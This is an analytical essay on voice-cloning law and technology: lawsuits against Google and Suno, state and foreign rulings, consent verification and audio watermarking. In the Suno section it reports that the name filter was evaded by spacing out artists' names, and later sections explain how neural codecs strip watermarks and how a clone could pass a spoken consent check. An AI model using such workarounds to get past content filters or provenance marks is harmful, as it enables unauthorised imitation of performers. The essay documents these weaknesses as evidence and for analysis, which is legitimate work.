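In *AI Voice Misappropriation Lawsuit Against Google Returns to California State Court*, the lawyer Steve Vondran (2026) recounts from the complaint that journalists, friends, former colleagues and users of the program asked Greene whether he had licensed his voice to Google. Their questions are better evidence than a friend's agreement that two clips sound alike, because the people asking thought of Greene without anyone suggesting him.

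He also cites a comparison of the two voices by a forensic company he does not name, which reported 53% to 60% confidence that Google had used his voice in training. The complaint, as quoted by PC Gamer, gives the scale as running from −100% to 100%, so 50% does not mean even odds. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) explains that any score above zero means the voices are similar, and that 53% to 60% counts as "relatively high" when one of them is artificial. The newspaper also notes that the complaint offers no proof that Google trained on his voice.

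The score is not that proof, because it measures resemblance, which both sides can explain. Google says it hired a man who happens to sound like Greene. It would be more informative to score other male public-radio hosts and the hired actor against the NotebookLM voice. If several of the hosts also reached 55%, the result for Greene would mean little. If the actor's ordinary speech reached 90%, Google's account would be much more plausible, but someone could still have asked him to sound like Greene, as Ford's agency asked Hedwig to sound like Midler.

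Google tried to move the case into federal court by arguing that Greene was really complaining about copied recordings, which would make it a copyright matter. In July 2026 Judge Charles Breyer sent the case back to the Californian courts. Vondran reports that Breyer saw the claims as directed at what the program produces, not at what Google fed into it, and that he rejected Google's argument that *Midler* applies only to human imitators. Breyer did not decide whether the host sounds like Greene. Coats (2026) reports in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* that a Californian judge overruled Google's demurrer in October, rejecting its argument that Greene would have no valid claim even if all his factual allegations were true. The case therefore continues, but Greene has not yet proved his allegations.

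If Google's account is right, a test based on recognition alone could let Greene stop an actor from selling his own voice. Thousands of people might hear Greene in that voice even though the actor was speaking naturally and had copied nobody. Noonan's rule avoids this by treating recognition as evidence of resemblance and holding the company responsible only if the imitation was deliberate. This requirement makes it harder for performers to prove their claims. Hedwig could testify about the instructions she had received, but a neural network cannot, so Greene will have to look for evidence in Google's training records and internal messages.

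Vondran expects Google to argue that conversational pauses and a public-radio delivery are common in broadcasting and so do not identify Greene in particular. Radio hosts learn that manner from one another, much as actresses who play boys learn how to voice them from other actresses.

### Voices that the public knows as somebody else's

German audiences know Manfred Lehmann's voice as that of Bruce Willis, whose films he dubbed. In August 2025 a regional court in Berlin ordered the operator of a YouTube channel to pay Lehmann 4,000 euros, the licence fee the operator should have paid for using an AI imitation of his voice in two videos. The right belonged to Lehmann even though many viewers presumably connected the voice with Willis's face and could not have named Lehmann. By the same reasoning, Tilley could claim the cartoon boy's voice even though his audience thinks of a drawing when it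 hears him.

The Beijing Internet Court had decided a case much like Lehrman's in April 2024. A voice actor surnamed Yin had recorded audiobooks for a media company, which gave recordings of her to a software firm. The firm used them to make a text-to-speech voice and put it on sale. The court held that a person's right in her voice extends to a synthetic version if the general public, or people in the relevant field, can connect it with her through its timbre, intonation and manner of pronunciation. It awarded her 250,000 yuan. The media company's copyright in the recordings did not entitle it to let others clone her voice.

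The Chinese test names two possible audiences, while the American opinions leave the audience vague. The narrower audience would help a performer whom only colleagues know. The test also counts intonation and manner of pronunciation as ways to recognise a person, though the advertisers in *Waits* would have classed at least some of these features as style. An actor's character voices often depend more on such features than on timbre, so the test may cover more of Tilley's range. It would also let her claim more of the techniques that other actors use.

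Japan's Ministry of Justice issued guidance in 2026 under which a character's name can identify the actor who plays the character. This matters to an actor whose audience knows the role and not the person. A clip labelled with the cartoon boy's name could then identify Tilley, because anyone can look up who plays the boy. But the same audio without the label might identify nobody, and a generator usually cannot control what title a user later gives a file.

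Kenjiro Tsuda sued TikTok over the clone of his voice. On 30 September 2026 the Tokyo District Court accepted that the law protects a person's voice against such use, but it dismissed his claim and made no order against the platform. Yamaguchi reported that the court also found that the clone infringed his rights, but accounts differ on this.

### "Readily identifiable"

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, defines a voice by whether people can recognise whose it is. It covers a sound that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether the recording contains the person's actual voice or a simulation. This removes the obstacle Midler met in California's statute, which did not count an imitation as her voice. The Act does not require the person to be famous.

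The NO FAKES bill uses nearly the same phrase but covers only highly realistic, computer-generated replicas. It therefore does not cover a human impressionist, whereas Tennessee's word "simulation" could be read to include one. The bill also seems to exclude a crude synthetic impression, even one that everyone recognises.

The difference in wording could affect Tilley's claim to the cartoon boy's voice. Under Tennessee's definition, she would argue that the voice is attributable to her because the cast list names her. Under the bill, she would have to show that it is readily identifiable as that of "an individual", and an opponent would answer that people identify it as a cartoon character's. The word "readily" weakens her position under both, since looking up a cast list takes some effort. Neither definition specifies whose recognition counts.

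Tennessee also allows claims against anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce people's voices or likenesses without authorisation. This covers a site that offers only celebrity clones, but probably not a general voice generator, even if some of its users clone performers every day. The NO FAKES bill had not become law by early December 2026.

### Deciding before anyone has listened

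Developers object that they cannot build any of this into a generator, which has to accept or refuse a request within moments. The jury in *Waits* heard numerous recordings, expert testimony and evidence of how the advertisers had behaved, all after the commercial had aired. Whether an audience will recognise the performer may also depend on facts that do not yet exist, such as the caption a user will add or how famous the performer will be next year. A developer who fears being wrong will refuse too many requests.

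Defenders of the audience test can reply that people in the decided cases had little trouble predicting whether an audience would recognise the performer. Tracy-Locke's musical director and executive producer both saw the problem before the commercial was broadcast, and the agency had a safer version ready. Ford's agency knew whose record it had played to Hedwig, and Lovo knew whose recordings it had bought. A company that receives a performer's name in a prompt, or a file of her speech, often has the same kind of warning and can understand it without a jury.

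Where there is no such warning, a company can sometimes test a voice on listeners itself. NotebookLM uses the same male host for a huge number of conversations, so testing his voice before release would have cost very little per use. The test needs a comparison because of what the experts in *Waits* said about expectations. Suppose that 200 people who know Tilley's audiobooks hear a new stock voice and say whom, if anyone, it brings to mind, while another 200 do the same for a real narrator of similar age and accent. If 90 people in the first group (45%) and 70 in the second (35%) name Tilley, the stock voice itself accounts for only about ten percentage points, because any narrator of that type would have produced the other 35. These figures are invented, but researchers who run surveys for trademark disputes use the same kind of control.

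No company can assemble a panel for each of the millions of clips that users make from their own uploads. It would have to use software instead, with a threshold chosen to predict what listeners would say. The measured signature then becomes a forecast of the audience's judgment, and a court can overrule that forecast. This is a better role for the signature, because a performer whom the software fails to recognise can still bring witnesses. The developer still carries some legal risk, as any business does when it must act on a lawyer's prediction.

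The reply is weakest for designed voices. A user who types "hoarse old woman, kindly, a little mocking" gives the developer no name or recording, and the resulting voice may exist for only one clip. If it sounds like Tilley's game character, neither the user nor the developer has imitated her deliberately, so under Noonan's rule she would have no claim. But once she complains, the developer knows about the resemblance. It can then play the voice to people who know the game, and stop offering it if they name her much more often than they do when they hear a similar voice.

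## Protecting the person but leaving style, characters and resemblance free

A narrow rule would forbid only passing off a clone as the real Joan Tilley. The developer could keep offering the voice of that hoarse old woman, even to players who think it sounds like Tilley.

Actors played witches and grandmothers in a cracked, breathy voice long before Tilley was born, and she presumably learned it from some of them. If the voice became hers once a game made it famous, an older colleague who had used it for thirty years would need her permission to continue. Some of her colleagues may play only boys, and the boy is one of Tilley's five voices, so a rule that covered her whole range would give her some control over their entire living.

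All speakers also share, to some degree, the features that make up a voice. The actors who sued Lovo listed pitch, cadence, breathiness and roughness among the things its clones had copied, according to Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* (2025). Genre and voice are also hard to separate. A writer for the Loyola of Los Angeles Entertainment Law Review describes getting several reggae tracks from the music generator Suno, one with a man singing in Jamaican Patois, and worrying that Suno might have appropriated somebody's voice. The singer may have resembled a particular person or just sounded like a reggae singer.

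The US Copyright Office accepted much of this reasoning in July 2024, when it recommended a federal right against digital replicas, meaning recordings or images that realistically but falsely depict a real person. Many artists had also asked for protection against AI output in their style. The Office took the concern seriously but left style out for the time being, noting that copyright has never protected style as such, which lets artists build on one another's work. It also thought existing law could deal with some of the harm. Copyright applies if the output is too close to a particular work, and trademark or publicity law may apply if a seller exploits the artist's name. Under the Office's proposal, people would be liable only if they knew they were distributing an unauthorised replica of a particular person, so chance resemblance would not count.

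The Copyright Office was slightly more favorable to artists in its May 2025 pre-publication report on AI training. It accepted that output in a creator's style can damage the market for that creator's work even when it copies no particular piece, and that this may weigh against a developer who claims fair use. That could make training more expensive, but it gives creators no right to stop imitations of their style.

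### The musicians' case against Suno

Suno's generator turns a text prompt into a finished song. On 31 August 2026 the songwriter Jason Isbell, the rock singer David Lowery, the blues musician Guy Forsyth and the saxophonist Eduardo Calle sued the company in federal court in Massachusetts and asked to represent other musicians. In their *Class Action Complaint* (2026) they rely on state publicity laws and an Illinois law on biometric data, and make no copyright claim. They argue that a performer's identity belongs to the performer even when a record company owns the recording.

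Their evidence consists largely of songs that Suno produced from a name alone. The prompt "Guy Forsyth" produced a blues-rock song of the same title with a male singer. The prompt "buddy guy" produced a slow Chicago blues whose vocals, the musicians say, evoke Buddy Guy's timbre, register and phrasing.

Suno filters some performers' names. When someone typed "taylor swift", Suno displayed a notice that it had replaced the prompt with "similar styles you might like", and suggested pop, country, country pop and synth-pop. Typing a space between the letters of a name got past the filter. A spaced-out "tom waits" produced a song in what the musicians describe as his gravelly, half-growled voice. Michael Jackson's name, also spaced out, produced two songs called "Glovebox Moonwalk", with a picture of a white glove.

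Suno's paying users can also save the vocals from one song and use them in another. The musicians saved the voices Suno had generated from the name of the country group The Chicks and used them in a jingle for Ford, the company Bette Midler sued.

Some of these examples are stronger evidence than others. The glove and the moonwalk show that part of the system connected the spaced-out letters with Jackson, but a language model writing the lyrics could do that without learning anything about his voice. Buddy Guy's example is better evidence because it concerns the singing itself. Calle's name produced Latin jazz with bursts of saxophone, which would fit many players. The musicians also include the composer Maria Schneider, arguing that a recognisable musical persona identifies someone as well as a voice does. Yet they insist that they claim no genre, style or musical idea, and without the style,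 Schneider's example rests on little more than her name.

Their case centres on the name, which they call a "retrieval key". They argue that since the user typed nothing else, whatever in the song suggests Buddy Guy must come from the way Suno built its product. It would help to compare songs made from a prompt for slow electric Chicago blues with raw male vocals. If those songs reminded listeners of Guy just as often, his name would have added nothing beyond the genre description.

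On 3 November, Suno asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that a prompt is the user's act and that its training data has no field for artists' names (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026, *Your voice is not a genre*). The musicians had anticipated the first point. They say that a user chooses which name to type, but only Suno could make the name affect the output, and it did so before any user arrived. This seems right, but it does not help a court decide whether the result is a performer's identity or just a style.

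Klein (2026), in *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*, reports that Suno says it converts an artist's name into descriptive tags, so that "Duran Duran" becomes new wave, synth-pop and pop rock. Its lawyers compare a prompt to a producer asking for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe", and argue that the First Amendment protects using names as shorthand for a sound. They add that Congress chose to leave style unprotected, so states may not protect it under another legal label.

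The comparison with a producer suits a guitar part or a way of writing lyrics better than it suits singing, because Ford's agency also told its singer to imitate a famous person, and that instruction helped Midler win. The tags are a better defence, if they work as Suno describes. Thousands of singers fit "pop" and "country", so a song made from those words alone would be lawful under a narrow rule. The names typed with spaces between the letters are harder for Suno to explain, since they apparently reached the model without being replaced by tags.

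Even if Suno won on style, it could still face copyright claims. Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno* (2026) reports that a court in a separate case let musicians proceed with a claim that Suno's songs are too similar to theirs, although the musicians had not identified which Suno songs copied which of their own.

On 24 November Isbell and the others filed an amended complaint with 16 more plaintiffs, including The Chicks and the estates of the salsa bandleader Willie Colón and the soul singer Sam Moore. *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) explains that Suno had questioned whether the original four could sue under the laws of states where they did not live. The new plaintiffs include living musicians from ten more states. The amended complaint also covers Suno's latest model, v6, which the company says it built from scratch using only licensed music.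 The musicians reply that a record label can license a recording but not the artist's identity. They allege that v6 still responds to names and that, when given "Willie Colón", it produced trombone salsa with his name in the lyrics.

The next day Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion to dismiss because the musicians had replaced the complaint that Suno was challenging. Suno can make the same arguments again, and Kelley has not ruled on the user's role, the tags, the First Amendment or the protection of style. The denial therefore doesn't support Houghton's conclusion that prompting by name is "rapidly becoming a major legal liability".

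### How far identity extends

The musicians concede that some of Suno's songs are imperfect imitations of the artists they evoke. They would lose under a rule limited to realistic clones, so they rely on *White v. Samsung*, a 1992 decision by the same federal appeals court that had ruled for Midler.

Vanna White turned the letters on the television game show *Wheel of Fortune*. One of a series of humorous Samsung advertisements set in the future showed a robot in a blonde wig, a gown and jewellery beside a board like the one on the show. Because no one could have mistaken the robot for White, the court rejected her claim under California's statute, which covers a person's "likeness". But it let her go to trial under the state's judge-made law, holding that an advertiser can exploit someone's identity without using their name, face or voice. A jury later awarded her $403,000.

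Judge Alex Kozinski dissented when the full court refused to reconsider the case. He argued that the robot evoked White mainly because of the game-show set, since plenty of women have blonde hair and wear gowns. In his view, the court had therefore given her an exclusive right in "what she does for a living". He also objected that the new right had no limits, unlike copyright, which leaves ideas free and allows fair use. White could now object to anything in an advertisement that reminded people of her. Kozinski thought this would harm later artists, who need to refer to and make fun of the culture around them.

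His point about the set applies to Tilley. If evoking the boy were enough, she could object to another actor who spoke the boy's catchphrase in a completely different voice.

*White* may also help the musicians less than they hope. Samsung chose every detail of its advertisement, while Suno's customers ask for songs that Suno has never heard. The musicians answer that Suno still sells the identity, even though it supplies it at a customer's request rather than in an advertisement. Kelley would have to extend *White* to accept that argument. She also has to apply the laws of many states, whose courts are not bound by a federal court's reading of Californian law.

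### When a studio owns the character

George Wendt and John Ratzenberger played Norm and Cliff, two regulars at the bar in the television comedy *Cheers*. Host International opened airport bars modelled on the set, under a licence from Paramount, which owned the show. The bars had two animatronic customers, which Host called Bob and Hank. The actors thought the figures looked like them and sued.

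Wendt and Ratzenberger accepted that they had no rights in the characters and claimed rights only in their own faces and bodies. In 1997 the appeals court in *Wendt v. Host International* held that an actor does not give up control of his likeness by playing a famous role, and that a jury should decide whether the robots resembled the two men. Kozinski dissented again when the court refused to rehear the case. Viewers know Norm only with Wendt's face, so any robot they recognise as Norm will also suggest Wendt. In Kozinski's view, the ruling let an actor veto a use of the character that its owner had licensed.

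Animated characters make this conflict easier to resolve, because a studio can keep the drawing and change the actor. Mel Blanc voiced Bugs Bunny for decades, and after his death in 1989 several actors took over the role, modelling their voices on his. If Blanc's rights had covered every voice in his range, his heirs could have stopped other actors from using those voices for Bugs Bunny and many of his other characters. Studios need to be able to recast a part, and the actors who take over need the work.

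A clone is different because the studio gets Blanc's own sound without hiring anyone to reproduce it. The Tokyo Ticker describes an emerging division in the United States and Japan in which the company owns the character, but the voice belongs to the person who supplied it. Under that division, the studio may give Tilley's boy character to another actor, but owning the character does not entitle it to clone her recordings.

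*Wendt* partly supports her, but an actor brings the same face to every role, whereas Tilley created the boy's voice for the part. The studio could argue that the voice, like his haircut, belongs to the character, especially if its director asked for the rasp and the lisp. She could answer that the director described a voice and she produced it with her own throat. A court would probably look first at her contract.

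### People who sound like someone else

Impressionists and tribute acts imitate performers openly. The NO FAKES bill would not restrict them when they use their own voices, but a platform that acts on similarity scores could still remove their recordings. *Elvis Presley Enterprises Takes Suno to Court Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act* (Vermeer, 2026) reports that Presley's company sued Suno on 6 November over songs that allegedly reproduce his voice. That claim fits a narrow rule better than Calle's does because it concerns a particular man's singing voice. But if a platform responded by blocking everything that sounds like Presley, it would also block recordings by the many people who make a living singing like him.

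An impressionist may want to license a synthetic version of her voice, including her impressions. She has agreed to the copying, but the performers listeners recognise in the impressions have not. A narrow rule would let her sell these as impressions, provided nobody presents them as the real performers. A rule based on recognition alone would let the performers she imitates stop her.

Hired actors can face the same accusation even when they imitate nobody, as the dispute over OpenAI's Sky voice suggests. Sky had been one of ChatGPT's voices since September 2023, but it became famous in May 2024, when OpenAI demonstrated a more conversational version of ChatGPT and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted the word "her". *Her* is a 2013 film in which Scarlett Johansson voices an AI system.

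Johansson said in a public statement that Altman had asked her in September 2023 to voice ChatGPT, that she had declined, and that he had contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration. She also said that her closest friends could not tell Sky's voice from hers. Her lawyers asked OpenAI how it had made the voice, and the company withdrew it.

OpenAI replied that the voice was another professional actress's natural speaking voice, and that it had cast her before Altman approached Johansson. The Washington Post examined casting documents and recordings that supported this account. The casting call had not asked for someone like Johansson, and the unnamed actress sounded like Sky when she auditioned. Her agent said that nobody had told her to imitate Johansson or the film.

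At NPR's request, researchers at Arizona State University compared Sky with recordings of about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky than 98% of the others were. But the software often rated Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's voices as even more similar, and neither actress was supposed to be the model for Sky.

Both accounts may be largely true. OpenAI could have hired an actress who used her natural voice, and Altman could later have enjoyed the resemblance and encouraged people to notice it. A company can also imitate someone without giving any instructions, by choosing a candidate who already sounds like that person. A narrow rule could penalise OpenAI for suggesting a connection with Johansson but let it keep the voice. OpenAI instead removed the actress's voice, Sky, from the product because it sounded like someone more famous.

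Makers of designed voices would have even more trouble with a broad rule. They can change a voice after a complaint, but the new version may resemble somebody else, and no list of protected performers includes everyone who might object. Larger companies could afford to investigate each complaint, but a small developer would probably withdraw the voice whether or not the complaint was justified.

### The boy and the old woman

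Performers reply that the narrow rule protects the wrong part of their work. Johansson's everyday voice is famous, so a clone of it plainly passes for her. Tilley's everyday voice is pleasant but could belong to many narrators. The boy's voice took her years to perfect, children recognise it after two words, and producers hire her for it. If the law treats the boy as a character type, it protects her everyday voice but not her most valuable one.

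They can also point out that imitation used to be limited by skill. A colleague who learns to sound like the boy still has to record the lines, and can take only so many jobs. A generator given a few seconds of the cartoon's audio can supply the voice to every customer at once, at almost no cost. Someone can therefore accept imitation by a colleague without having to accept it from a generator.

This reply is convincing about copies made from Tilley's recordings. Suppose a user uploads a clip from the cartoon and makes the boy endorse a brand of sweets. On the strictest reading of the narrow rule, Tilley has no claim, because the audience thinks it is hearing a cartoon character. The Copyright Office's definition could still cover the clip if a court decides that it includes false performances by actors whose names the audience doesn't know. Tilley would then control clones of the boy, but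 other women could still play boys who sound like him.

The reply is weaker when nobody has used her recordings. A user who asks for "a cheeky ten-year-old with a raspy voice" has given a description that fits many animated boys. If the result resembles Tilley's, that may be because she and the generator learned from the same tradition. Typing the boy's own name raises the question in the Suno case. The user gets only a type of voice if the developer really turns the name into "young, cheeky, raspy", but gets Tilley's voice if the model has learned the boy's voice from the cartoon and the name calls it up.

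The old woman's voice has less protection than the boy's because it is more common and fewer people know who performs it. A narrow rule leaves the designed version of her on sale, even after Tilley complains and a panel of players names her. Tilley may lose work as a result. Defenders of the rule have to accept that loss, because the only way to prevent it is to give Tilley a claim against other actors who play hoarse, kindly old women. The rule can still prohibit a clone made from the game's audio, but Tilley may be unable to prove that the voice she hears is one.

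## Requiring permission and marking every synthetic voice

Tilley would have less to prove if developers had to record where each synthetic voice came from. A rule based on this idea would let developers clone the voices only of people who have agreed, and would require them to put a traceable mark on everything their generators produce, whoever it sounds like.

Under this rule, the developer has to show whose recordings it used and that the speaker agreed, and it should be able to show both from its own files. Nobody has to define what counts as Joan Tilley's voice, measure how close another voice is to hers, or ask an audience whom it reminds them of.

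A permission rule makes several hard cases easy. The troll voice that a user makes from Tilley's narration reminds nobody of her, so an audience test would not cover it and a voice signature would probably not detect it. But it clearly breaches the permission rule, because the user had no right to upload the narration. Her whispered tracks get as much protection as her audiobooks, although few people could identify her from them. Her colleagues can also keep using their own voices, so another woman who plays cartoon boys could license a clone of herself, and the Sky actress's voice could have stayed in ChatGPT.

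Lawsuits also suggest that it is better to argue about where a voice came from than about whom it sounds like. Lehrman and Sage's contract claim against Lovo did not depend on anyone recognising them. In David Greene's dispute with Google, a signed consent from the hired actor, linked to the recordings used to make the NotebookLM voice, would show whose voice was used, which comparing the two voices cannot do.

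Marking matters when someone clones a voice despite the permission checks, because the mark identifies the company that generated the clip, and the company's records show which account was used.

The rule is harder to comply with if it covers training. A zero-shot generator copies a voice from one person's sample, but it was trained on recordings of many other people. Most services could comply quickly if only the sample needed permission, but a developer who scraped audio from the web would have to start again if every voice in the training data needed it.

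### Checking that the speaker agreed

Ticking a box to confirm permission does not prove that the user has it. In a filing that makes roughly this complaint, the Consumer Federation of America alleges that Speechify, a text-to-speech company, lets users certify for themselves that they may clone a voice and opens accounts without verifying anyone's identity.

A stronger check makes the speaker take part. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* sets out a version in which the cloning system stays locked until the speaker has agreed aloud:

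1. The service composes a new sentence of about 20 words, which states that the speaker consents and names the model that will clone the voice.
2. The speaker reads it into a microphone.
3. Speech-recognition software transcribes the recording and checks that the speaker said those words.
4. If the words match, the service unlocks the cloning system.

The new wording stops a user from submitting an old recording of Tilley, and the model's name stops consent given to one company from being used at another. Hugging Face also observed that some systems can now clone a voice from a single sentence, so the consent recording can double as the reference audio, and the system then copies the same voice Tilley used to give consent.

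Many clones need more audio than that. If the user uploads separate reference recordings, the service needs a fifth step, in which speaker-matching software compares them with the consent sentence. Without this step, a user could read the sentence in his own voice and then upload one of Tilley's audiobooks.

Someone who has already cloned Tilley's voice with a tool that has weaker safeguards can make the clone read the sentence, and a good clone will pass both the transcription check and the voice match. So the service would also need software that recognises synthetic speech.

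ElevenLabs, one of the largest voice-generation companies, uses a check of this kind for its "professional" clones. The user submits a recording, and the system either accepts it or returns an error, according to the company's *Verify PVC verification captcha*. In a 2025 description of its safeguards, ElevenLabs wrote that this technology ensures that users of its high-fidelity tool "can only clone their own voice". It did not make that claim for all its cloning tools, and it gave no error rates.

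According to the same description, ElevenLabs also has "no-go voices", a safety tool that detects and blocks voices the company considers especially high-risk. ElevenLabs evidently did not think permission alone was enough. To block someone's voice, it has to decide which outputs count as theirs, which is the question the permission rule was supposed to avoid.

### Where range returns

Suppose Tilley wants to license the cartoon boy's voice. She reads the consent sentence in her ordinary voice and uploads recordings of the boy. The software handles deliberate changes of voice poorly, so it may well classify the recordings as coming from two different people. The service could loosen its threshold for a match, but then a stranger with a vaguely similar voice could consent on her behalf.

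She could instead read the sentence as the boy. This works well when that recording is also the reference audio, because she has then agreed in the voice she is licensing. But other actresses can do a raspy ten-year-old, and one of them could read the sentence, upload Tilley's cartoon and pass the voice match. The studio may also own the cartoon's soundtrack, in which case the service would need the studio's permission as well as Tilley's.

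Licence terms raise a similar difficulty. Tilley may agree to a clone of her narrating voice, and a customer may then tell the generator to make it whisper or sound like a child. If the result is close to the boy's voice, she has to know whether the licence covers it. A careful contract would list the voices she is licensing and forbid the rest, or charge more for them. That list is a definition of the person after all, although Tilley negotiates it herself instead of having an engineer or judge impose it.

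The check can reject the right person if her voice has changed with age. At seventy, Tilley might want to license the voice on her early audiobooks, but her consent sentence may no longer match them. If she has lost her voice to illness, she cannot read the sentence at all. The service would have to verify her identity from documents and a signed contract, as a publisher would.

Mel Blanc is dead, so he cannot read a sentence either. His estate could agree for him, but the service would have to establish who controls the estate and whether the law gives it any rights in his voice. Requiring permission is simpler than a test of resemblance in one respect, because the estate's permission would cover only recordings that Blanc made, while software comparing voices might confuse him with his successors as Bugs Bunny.

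### How a watermark works

A watermark is a signal hidden in the sound itself. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content* (Serra, Araz and colleagues, 2026), a study for the European Commission, uses AudioSeal as its example of a modern watermarking system. Researchers at Meta published AudioSeal in 2024, and anyone can download it.

AudioSeal consists of two neural networks, an embedding network and a detector. The embedding network takes a finished waveform and a short message, and computes a faint signal as long as the waveform. Software adds this signal to the waveform as a mark. The detector estimates the probability that a recording contains the mark and what the message is.

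The detector can locate a mark in time because it gives a separate probability for every audio sample, and digital speech commonly has 16,000 samples a second. If someone inserts two seconds of cloned speech into a genuine one-minute interview with Tilley, only about 3% of the recording carries the mark. An average over the whole minute could easily hide the mark, but the sample-by-sample probabilities should jump for those two seconds.

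Engineers train the two networks together. According to *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026), neural systems of this type pursue three aims at once, namely that the mark is inaudible, that the message is recoverable and that both survive changes to the audio. In simplified form, training minimises

*L* = *αL*(sound) + *βL*(presence) + *γL*(message).

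The first term grows with the audible difference between the original and the marked version. The second penalises the detector for wrong answers about where the mark is. For one sample it equals −ln *p* if the sample carries the mark and −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not, where *p* is the probability the detector gives that the mark is present. For a marked sample, the penalty is 0.11 when *p* is 0.9 and 2.3 when *p* is 0.1. Engineers teach the detector to locate the mark by training it on clips in which only some stretches carry it. The third term applies the same kind of penalty to each bit of the message.

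During training, software compresses the marked audio, filters it or adds noise before the detector receives it, so the embedding network learns to put the mark where it will survive these changes. The weights *α*, *β* and *γ* set the balance between robustness and sound quality, since a stronger mark survives more but is easier to hear. Serra and colleagues warn that training with more and more distortions also harms the sound, because the network has to make the mark in every clip survive the worst of them.

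Serra and colleagues give the length of AudioSeal's message as 32 bits, while *CRAW* (2026), which tested the released version, gives 16. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 different messages and 32 allow about 4.3 billion, but 32 bits can hold only four letters of plain text. The mark is therefore too short for Tilley's name or the terms of her licence, but it can hold a number that somebody then has to look up in a database.

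Developers also have to decide what rate of false alarms they will tolerate on unmarked audio. They can run the detector on a collection of unmarked recordings and choose a threshold that almost none of them reach. The collection has to be very large, because even if none of 10,000 recordings sets off the detector, the true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as three in 10,000, which would mean 300 false alarms for every million unmarked clips.

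A watermark's designer can also set the false-match rate through the message it carries. Suppose a detector reads 32 bits and declares a match if at least 28 agree with a known message. If unmarked audio produces random bits, the chance of a match by luck is 41,449 in 2³², or about one in 104,000. But if the company gives 1,000 customers a message each and compares every clip with all of them, the chance that an unmarked clip matches at least one rises to about 1%. Voice signatures have the same problem when the roster of performers is long, but only a watermark's designer can reduce it by making the message longer.

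### Signed metadata

A developer can also label the file without changing the sound. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. As Serra and colleagues describe it, software collects statements about the audio, such as which model made it and from what prompt, and adds a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. The developer then signs the whole record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and detect any later change to the audio or the record.

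Such a record can hold details that don't fit in a watermark. It could name Tilley, identify the licensed voice as the boy and link to the contract. It also leaves the sound untouched, and forging the signature is nearly impossible.

But the record is easy to lose. Compressing the file or converting it to another format changes the bytes, and Serra and colleagues conclude that the record does not survive such processing. A user can also delete it. Even when the record survives, the signature proves only who made a statement, not that the statement is true. This matters to performers because a careless company could sign a record saying that Tilley had consented when a user had merely claimed so.

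A watermark that survives conversion can carry the number of a signed record, so that software can find the record again after the file has lost it. ElevenLabs hopes to add this feature, according to Fletcher's *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*. The company adopted SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, in June 2026 and uses it alongside C2PA records.

### What watermarks survive

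Serra and colleagues report that AudioSeal and an older system, Audiowmark, both detect their marks almost perfectly in unaltered audio. Neural systems also did well in early tests on processed audio. In a 2023 comparison they cite, common changes to the sound raised Audiowmark's share of wrongly read bits from about 3% to 14%, while WavMark, a neural system, stayed at about 0.5%. A later study found that AudioSeal did even better.

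Inaudible marks fared much worse when researchers began to test them against neural codecs. Ordinary compression discards detail from a waveform, whereas a neural codec turns the sound into a compact series of codes and then generates new audio from them. It keeps only what it needs for the result to sound right, so it can leave out an inaudible mark. These codecs are becoming common in compression and are part of many voice generators, so a mark may disappear without anyone trying to remove it.

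*CRAW* compared six watermarks, using the released versions of five earlier ones. Its tests included common edits such as cropping, three neural codecs, two speech-cleaning programs and two programs that rebuild a waveform from a simplified description. The results below are F1 scores, which combine the share of marked clips a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

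| Watermark | Front cropped | Middle cropped | EnCodec, a neural codec, at 6 kbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WavMark | 0.014 | 0.023 | 0.000 |
| AudioSeal | 0.101 | 0.995 | 0.150 |
| TimbreWatermark | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.072 |
| WMCodec | 0.308 | 0.163 | 0.033 |
| AWARE | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.252 |
| CRAW | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.987 |

If AudioSeal raised no false alarms, its score of 0.150 means it found only about 8% of the marked clips. Its failure on clips cropped at the front is odd for a detector that examines every sample. CRAW's score on EnCodec is impressive because its developers did not use that codec in training.

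Other studies from 2026 found the same weakness. In *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026), AudioSeal survived one neural codec and failed badly on four others. The researchers also trained their own watermark against several codecs, one at a time. Training with either of two codecs made it much more robust to attacks not used in training than the other codecs did, and training with both together worked best. That version still scored at or below 90% on the codecs it was trained with, and echoing rooms and repeated regeneration remained difficult. *NeuMark* (2026) reports that AudioSeal and WavMark remain highly competitive under conventional processing but degrade severely after a neural codec. Every method it tested had difficulty with changes of speed.

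The more promising systems add the mark as the generator produces the sound. Many speech generators choose audio codes in sequence, much as a language model chooses words. *MARC* (2026) hides its message in those choices and groups codes that codecs tend to substitute for each other, so that a substitution damages the message less. After seven kinds of compression and regeneration, its detector read between 95% and 99% of the bits correctly, where guessing would give 50%. *MusicMark* (2026) applies a similar idea to generated music. It still detected every marked track after the neural codecs it tested, while detection fell severely for most watermarks added to finished music.

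These five studies each present a new watermark and find that it beats its rivals, so their scores for their own systems deserve some caution. The poor results for AudioSeal are more believable because several groups reached them separately, and because Serra and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which regeneration removed both older and neural watermarks. They also cite a 2025 finding that no available audio watermark reliably survives being played through a loudspeaker and recorded again, as happens when a child films the television with a phone.

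Performers would want to know whether a mark holds up equally well in all their voices. The main results in *CRAW* and *MARC* do not show this, because both papers group scores by what happened to the file rather than by how the speaker used her voice. *MARC*'s scores also come partly from a model answering questions about finance, which is very different from a character voice such as a shouting troll. There is some reason to expect differences between voices, because loud sounds can hide a stronger mark than quiet ones. A whisper therefore probably leaves less room for a mark than a shout.

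*MusicMark* tests marked music, including tracks that someone has turned into cover versions. But the instruments carry the mark too, so a detector might recognise the full song and still fail on the vocals once a user has separated them. A singer whose voice has been cloned needs a separate test of the vocals.

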